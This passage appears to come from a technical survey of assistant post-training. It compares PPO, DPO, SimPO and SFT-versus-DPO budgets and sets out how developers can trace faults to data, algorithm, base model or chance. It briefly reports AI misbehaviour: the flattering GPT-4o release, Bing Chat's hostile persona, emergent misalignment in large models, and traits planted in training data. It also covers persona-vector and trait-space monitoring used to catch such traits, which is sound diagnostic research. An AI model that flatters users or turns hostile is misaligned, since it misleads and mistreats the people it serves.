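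Xu and colleagues also prove that every solution PPO can reach minimizes the DPO loss, but that some models that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO can't reach, because DPO doesn't score answers outside its training pairs. Suppose a starting model gives two answers equally often and never gives a third, and the training data is a single comparison between the first two. A model that gives the winner 10% of the time and the third answer 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't reach that model because its KL penalty rules out answers the starting model never gives.

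### Experiments that vary the data

Researchers at Ai2 ran a broader comparison in the same year, with more emphasis on data. They trained one SFT model on each of 14 existing preference datasets. Varied synthetic data with a separate rating for each quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, worked best. Correctly identifying the better answer in each pair mattered more than the quality of the answers themselves. PPO also beat DPO across these datasets, although *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO's advantage in Ai2's experiments as slight.

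The two teams agree that PPO did better than DPO. They differ in emphasis mainly because they varied different things. Xu and colleagues compared algorithms on a few datasets, including programming tasks on which DPO failed completely, while the Ai2 team compared many datasets of very uneven quality. A factor looks more important when an experiment varies it more widely, so neither result shows how much data matters in general relative to the algorithm.

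Spangher and colleagues tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best performers included DPO, GRPO, a form of REINFORCE, and training on the best of several sampled answers, but not PPO. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because this version of DPO collected new comparisons throughout training and so avoided the handicap of old data that Tang and colleagues had studied.

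Their test also had trouble detecting differences because the model that judged the answers was right only about 70% of the time. If a method truly won 80% of its comparisons, its measured win rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The team tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, but the settings they list for PPO do not include batch size, which had made a large difference to Xu and colleagues' programming results.

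### Tülu 3, stage by stage

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the scores of Ai2's Tülu 3 assistants after each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
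| Instructions with checkable limits | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The DPO stage accounts for nearly all of the improvement in chat after SFT and for most of the loss in safety. A developer who saw only the final model might blame the safety data in the SFT set, even though that data had worked well.

The team also retrained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model with one group of datasets missing at a time.

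| Removed from the SFT data | Chat | Checkable limits | School mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations with GPT-4) | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Synthetic exercises for particular skills | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Removing each dataset mostly damaged the skill it covered. WildChat supplied only about a tenth of the prompts, but removing it cut the chat score by 40%. This is good evidence that assistants fail where they lack examples, though the later DPO stage might have made up some of the loss.

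Ai2 compared algorithms too, starting from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7 across its tests. The best scores were 55.2 for ordinary DPO, 55.5 for PPO, and 57.3 for a version of DPO that corrects for answer length. But that version's scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on its settings. Ai2 also made six attempts with it, compared with two for PPO and one for ordinary DPO, so part of its lead may be due to the extra tuning.

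Better preference data had an effect of about the same size. Ai2's own mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the small model and 3.3 for the large one. When the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 preference pairs to 383,000 by reusing the same prompts, the average score stayed about the same. Switching among five language models to judge the answers changed the average by only 0.7 points.

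Chance can matter as much as any of these choices. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model differed only in their random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples, but their average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five runs of the small model stayed within 0.3 points of each other. These results make it easier to believe Hubinger's suggestion that Bing's persona might be partly due to chance, although average test scores don't measure persona.

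### Three lines of training from one Olmo 3 base

Olmo 3 allows a different comparison because Ai2 trained several assistants from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Think models improved with each successive stage of training: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They also removed problems from RL-Zero's data that overlapped with the base model's training text, so that recalled answers would not be mistaken for effects of reinforcement learning.

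If a habit appears in the Instruct model but not in RL-Zero, it probably came from SFT or DPO. It may predate the Instruct data, though. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which compares 13 of these models, Instruct's SFT stage began from the Think model's SFT version. That version had already trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models.

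### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with sound data and a sound algorithm can still divide its training examples badly between SFT and DPO. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of examples and varied the share used for SFT, with the rest going to DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and some smaller models on summarizing, helpfulness, following instructions with checkable constraints, and school mathematics, using totals of 100 to 20,000 examples.

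Below about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was usually best to use most of them as preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

Leaving out SFT altogether also hurt results, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, and 10,000 preference pairs taught it some step-by-step working but not the required format. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. Raghavendra's summary of the research explains that a little SFT teaches the model the style of reasoning, and preference training can then improve accuracy. The model needed a few hundred demonstrations before DPO, but someone who saw only the failed run might blame DPO itself.

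Prices did not change the advice much. Using GPT-4o, the team paid $0.0023 for each written answer and $0.0011 for each comparison. Published estimates for human work are $0.50–1.00 per answer and $0.67 per comparison. SFT remained the better purchase only for small budgets, or when an answer cost much less than a comparison. The team trained one skill at a time on single replies, so a developer who wants good long conversations can't rely on the exact proportions from this experiment.

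### A 2026 comparison across model sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 experiments on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using the same code for every algorithm. Li trained all the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that models of two of these sizes solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the frozen reference model and adjusts for response length.

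| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0 | not run |

SimPO went from last place among these methods to first. Most of that reversal seems to come from answer format. The main score counted an answer only if it appeared in the expected form. A looser check, which looks for the answer anywhere in the text, raises the larger SFT model's score by 3.9 points, to about 80.3, and lowers the SimPO model's by 4.9, to about 80.9. SimPO's lead therefore shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6.

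The choice of algorithm also made almost no difference outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on harder mathematics and 0.47 on general reasoning tests.

Li then compared DPO with 19 variants, training each five times. None was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse. The best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but even that gain was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the test could easily have missed moderate gains.

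Li ranks the factors by their effect on GSM8K: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online rather than offline training, and 1 for the exact loss function. The ranking leaves out data because Li did not vary it separately. SFT used reference solutions while DPO used pairs of the model's own answers, so some of the effect credited to the type of training may come from the data. Li advises developers to invest in better data instead of new loss functions. That may be good advice, but these experiments only support the part about loss functions.

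### From small models to commercial ones

In Tülu 3, the preference stage changed chat and safety scores by similar amounts at two model sizes. It raised the chat score by 21.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 23.3 at 70 billion, and lowered the safety score by 5.9 and 5.4 points respectively. Gains in mathematics and instruction-following were much smaller for the larger model, which had less room to improve.

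Rankings of algorithms are less reliable. SimPO's rank depended on model size in Li's experiments, and PPO's advantage in programming grew with model size in Xu and colleagues' work. Some faults may hardly appear in small models. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

Commercial assistants are larger than the models in most of the controlled experiments, and their developers can train them in many rounds, use live ratings from customers and teach them to use tools over long sessions. Most of the experiments trained a model once and scored single replies, often to problems with one right answer. They are good evidence that a cause can produce a given fault, but weak evidence of how much it contributes to a commercial assistant's faults. The findings on missing or mislabelled data probably apply best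 to commercial assistants, because the damage depends less on the details of the training algorithm.

### Finding the fault in one model

For a developer trying to find out what went wrong in its own training run, the easiest first step is to assemble a fixed set of prompts that trigger the fault, including whole conversations if the fault appears late in them, and set a rule for counting failures. The set has to be large. Suppose the fault appears in 5% of answers before a training stage and 10% after it. With 200 answers from each model, the difference is about 1.9 times its standard error, which could be luck. With 1,000 answers from each, it is about 4.3 times.

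The developer can then give the base model the same requests with a good few-shot prompt. If it fails no matter how the developer words the prompt, more preference training is unlikely to help. As a further check, the developer can train a different base model on the same data. After training on Ai2's SFT data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on a test of competition mathematics and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Much of the Llama model's weakness therefore came from its base.

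If the base model can do the task, the next step is to test the saved copy from each stage, known as a checkpoint. A jump at one stage shows where the fault became visible, but its cause may lie earlier. DPO can amplify a habit that SFT introduced. To find out, the developer has to retrain with different data, ideally changing the SFT data and the preference data both separately and together. In this invented example, the figures are failure rates:

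| | Old preference pairs | New preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old SFT data | 20% | 3% |
| New SFT data | 4% | 2% |

Replacing the SFT data removes 16 points, replacing the preference pairs removes 17, and replacing both removes only 18. The fault depended on both, so it makes little sense to attribute a separate share to each. Replacing only the less expensive of the two would nearly fix it.

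A developer can choose a dataset to remove by searching for examples that resemble the bad answers, as Murray and colleagues did with TURF. To test the preference data, the developer keeps the SFT checkpoint, prompts and algorithm fixed and has different people or models choose the preferred answers. To test the algorithm, the developer keeps those choices fixed and replaces offline DPO with an online method. Each version needs several runs with different seeds, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

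*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tests remedies on faults that the researchers planted, so their source is known. They added mild doses of traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance to SFT and DPO data, and the model learned each one. How often a trait appeared could depend on the set of test prompts, so a developer whose test is too narrow might miss it. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones, presumably because a broad trait such as cheerfulness is spread thinly over many words.

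### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can also look for what training changed by comparing the activity inside the network before and after training, a method called model diffing. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a growing body of work finds that fine-tuning mainly adjusts circuits the base model already had. This fits the view that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities.

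However, the tools can mislead. A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of concepts for two models and shows which concepts each model uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that when the standard version was applied to Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, it often made concepts that both models had look like products of chat training. Training the crosscoder with a different loss greatly reduced the problem. A developer relying on the standard version could blame chat training for something the model learned in pretraining.

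### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure and control character traits inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, the model answers questions under instructions to flatter the user and again under instructions not to. The vector is the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases:

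v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. A developer can also use the vector to screen training data. For a prompt x with a training answer y, let y′ be the answer the model would have given by itself, and let h be the average activity over an answer. The example's score is

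s = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

A high score means the training answer would pull the model towards the trait. Suppose activity consists of two numbers and v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). If the training answer differs from the model's own by (1, 2), the score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A difference of (2, −1) is just as large but scores only 0.4, because little of it lies in the direction of the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because the model would already give a flattering reply to some prompts.

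*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on health questions, examples that moved the model's activity further along an "evil" vector led to more evil behaviour after training. Answers written in an evil character's voice moved the activity much further than merely incorrect advice did.

Other work uses similar directions to monitor training or to find which training examples affect a trait. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) fixes a set of trait directions in the starting model, then measures at every checkpoint how far training has moved the model along each one. A developer could use this to notice a change before it is obvious in conversation. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks training examples by their effect on traits such as sycophancy and checks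 the ranking by retraining. If the ranking is right, removing the top examples should weaken the trait more than removing the bottom ones.

That check matters because a high score is only a prediction. The method also finds only traits that someone thought to describe. A developer could screen for sycophancy or hostility, but would be unlikely to think of screening for a habit of rejecting correct sums.

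### Which test separates which cause

| Candidate cause | What it predicts | Test that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data of the right kind | Failures cluster in situations that are rare in the SFT data | Add examples of those situations and retrain, with the method unchanged |
| Poor preference data | The fault grows during preference training, and the reward model scores faulty answers highly | Have better judges choose the winners again, then retrain on the same answers |
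| A weaker substitute for RLHF | The fault persists with good data | Keep the SFT model and the comparisons, and switch to an online method |
| Unintended patterns | The fault follows a phrase or format with no bearing on the request | Change that feature in the prompt, then retrain without the suspect dataset |
| Training on gradable tasks | The fault grows in the last stage while task scores rise | Repeat that stage with a reward for good conversation added |
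| A weak or fragile base model | The base fails under every prompt, or small updates damage it | Give another base the same post-training, or use smaller updates |
| Chance | Identical recipes produce different assistants | Repeat the run with several seeds |
| The prompt or search results | The fault disappears without them | Run the same model on the bare conversation |

Several rows can apply to the same assistant. The tests can also overlap, because switching to an online method changes both the algorithm and the answers the model learns from. A developer can separate these two effects by saving the online answers and training on them offline, as Tang and colleagues did.

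### Why outsiders can seldom run the tests

Most of these tests require a base model, intermediate checkpoints, training data or the ability to retrain. Users of a commercial assistant have only the finished model, which often runs with instructions they can't see. They can reword prompts, count failures and compare one release with the next, but a new release may change the base model, data, algorithm and instructions together. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra share a base model.

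Models with downloadable weights are easier to study. If the developer also releases the base model, anyone can prompt it or compare its internals with the chat model's. But retraining without a suspect dataset requires the training data, which few developers publish. *Represented but misread* examined six base models from four developers, and only three of the six came with published training data and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training.

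Cost is not the main obstacle to these experiments for models as open as Tülu 3. Its SFT and DPO stages took about 270 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter version and 4,400 for the 70-billion-parameter one, or roughly $800 and $13,000 per run at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes. Outsiders cannot repeat a company's private recipe, whatever their budget.

Companies can run these tests but rarely publish the results. OpenAI, for example, could have retrained the flattering version of GPT-4o without the reward from users' ratings, but it has published no such comparison. A simpler and useful test for Bing Chat would have been to give the GPT-4 base model the same instructions, search results and hostile conversations as the launch model and see whether it replied the same way. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could have run that test, and neither has published a result.
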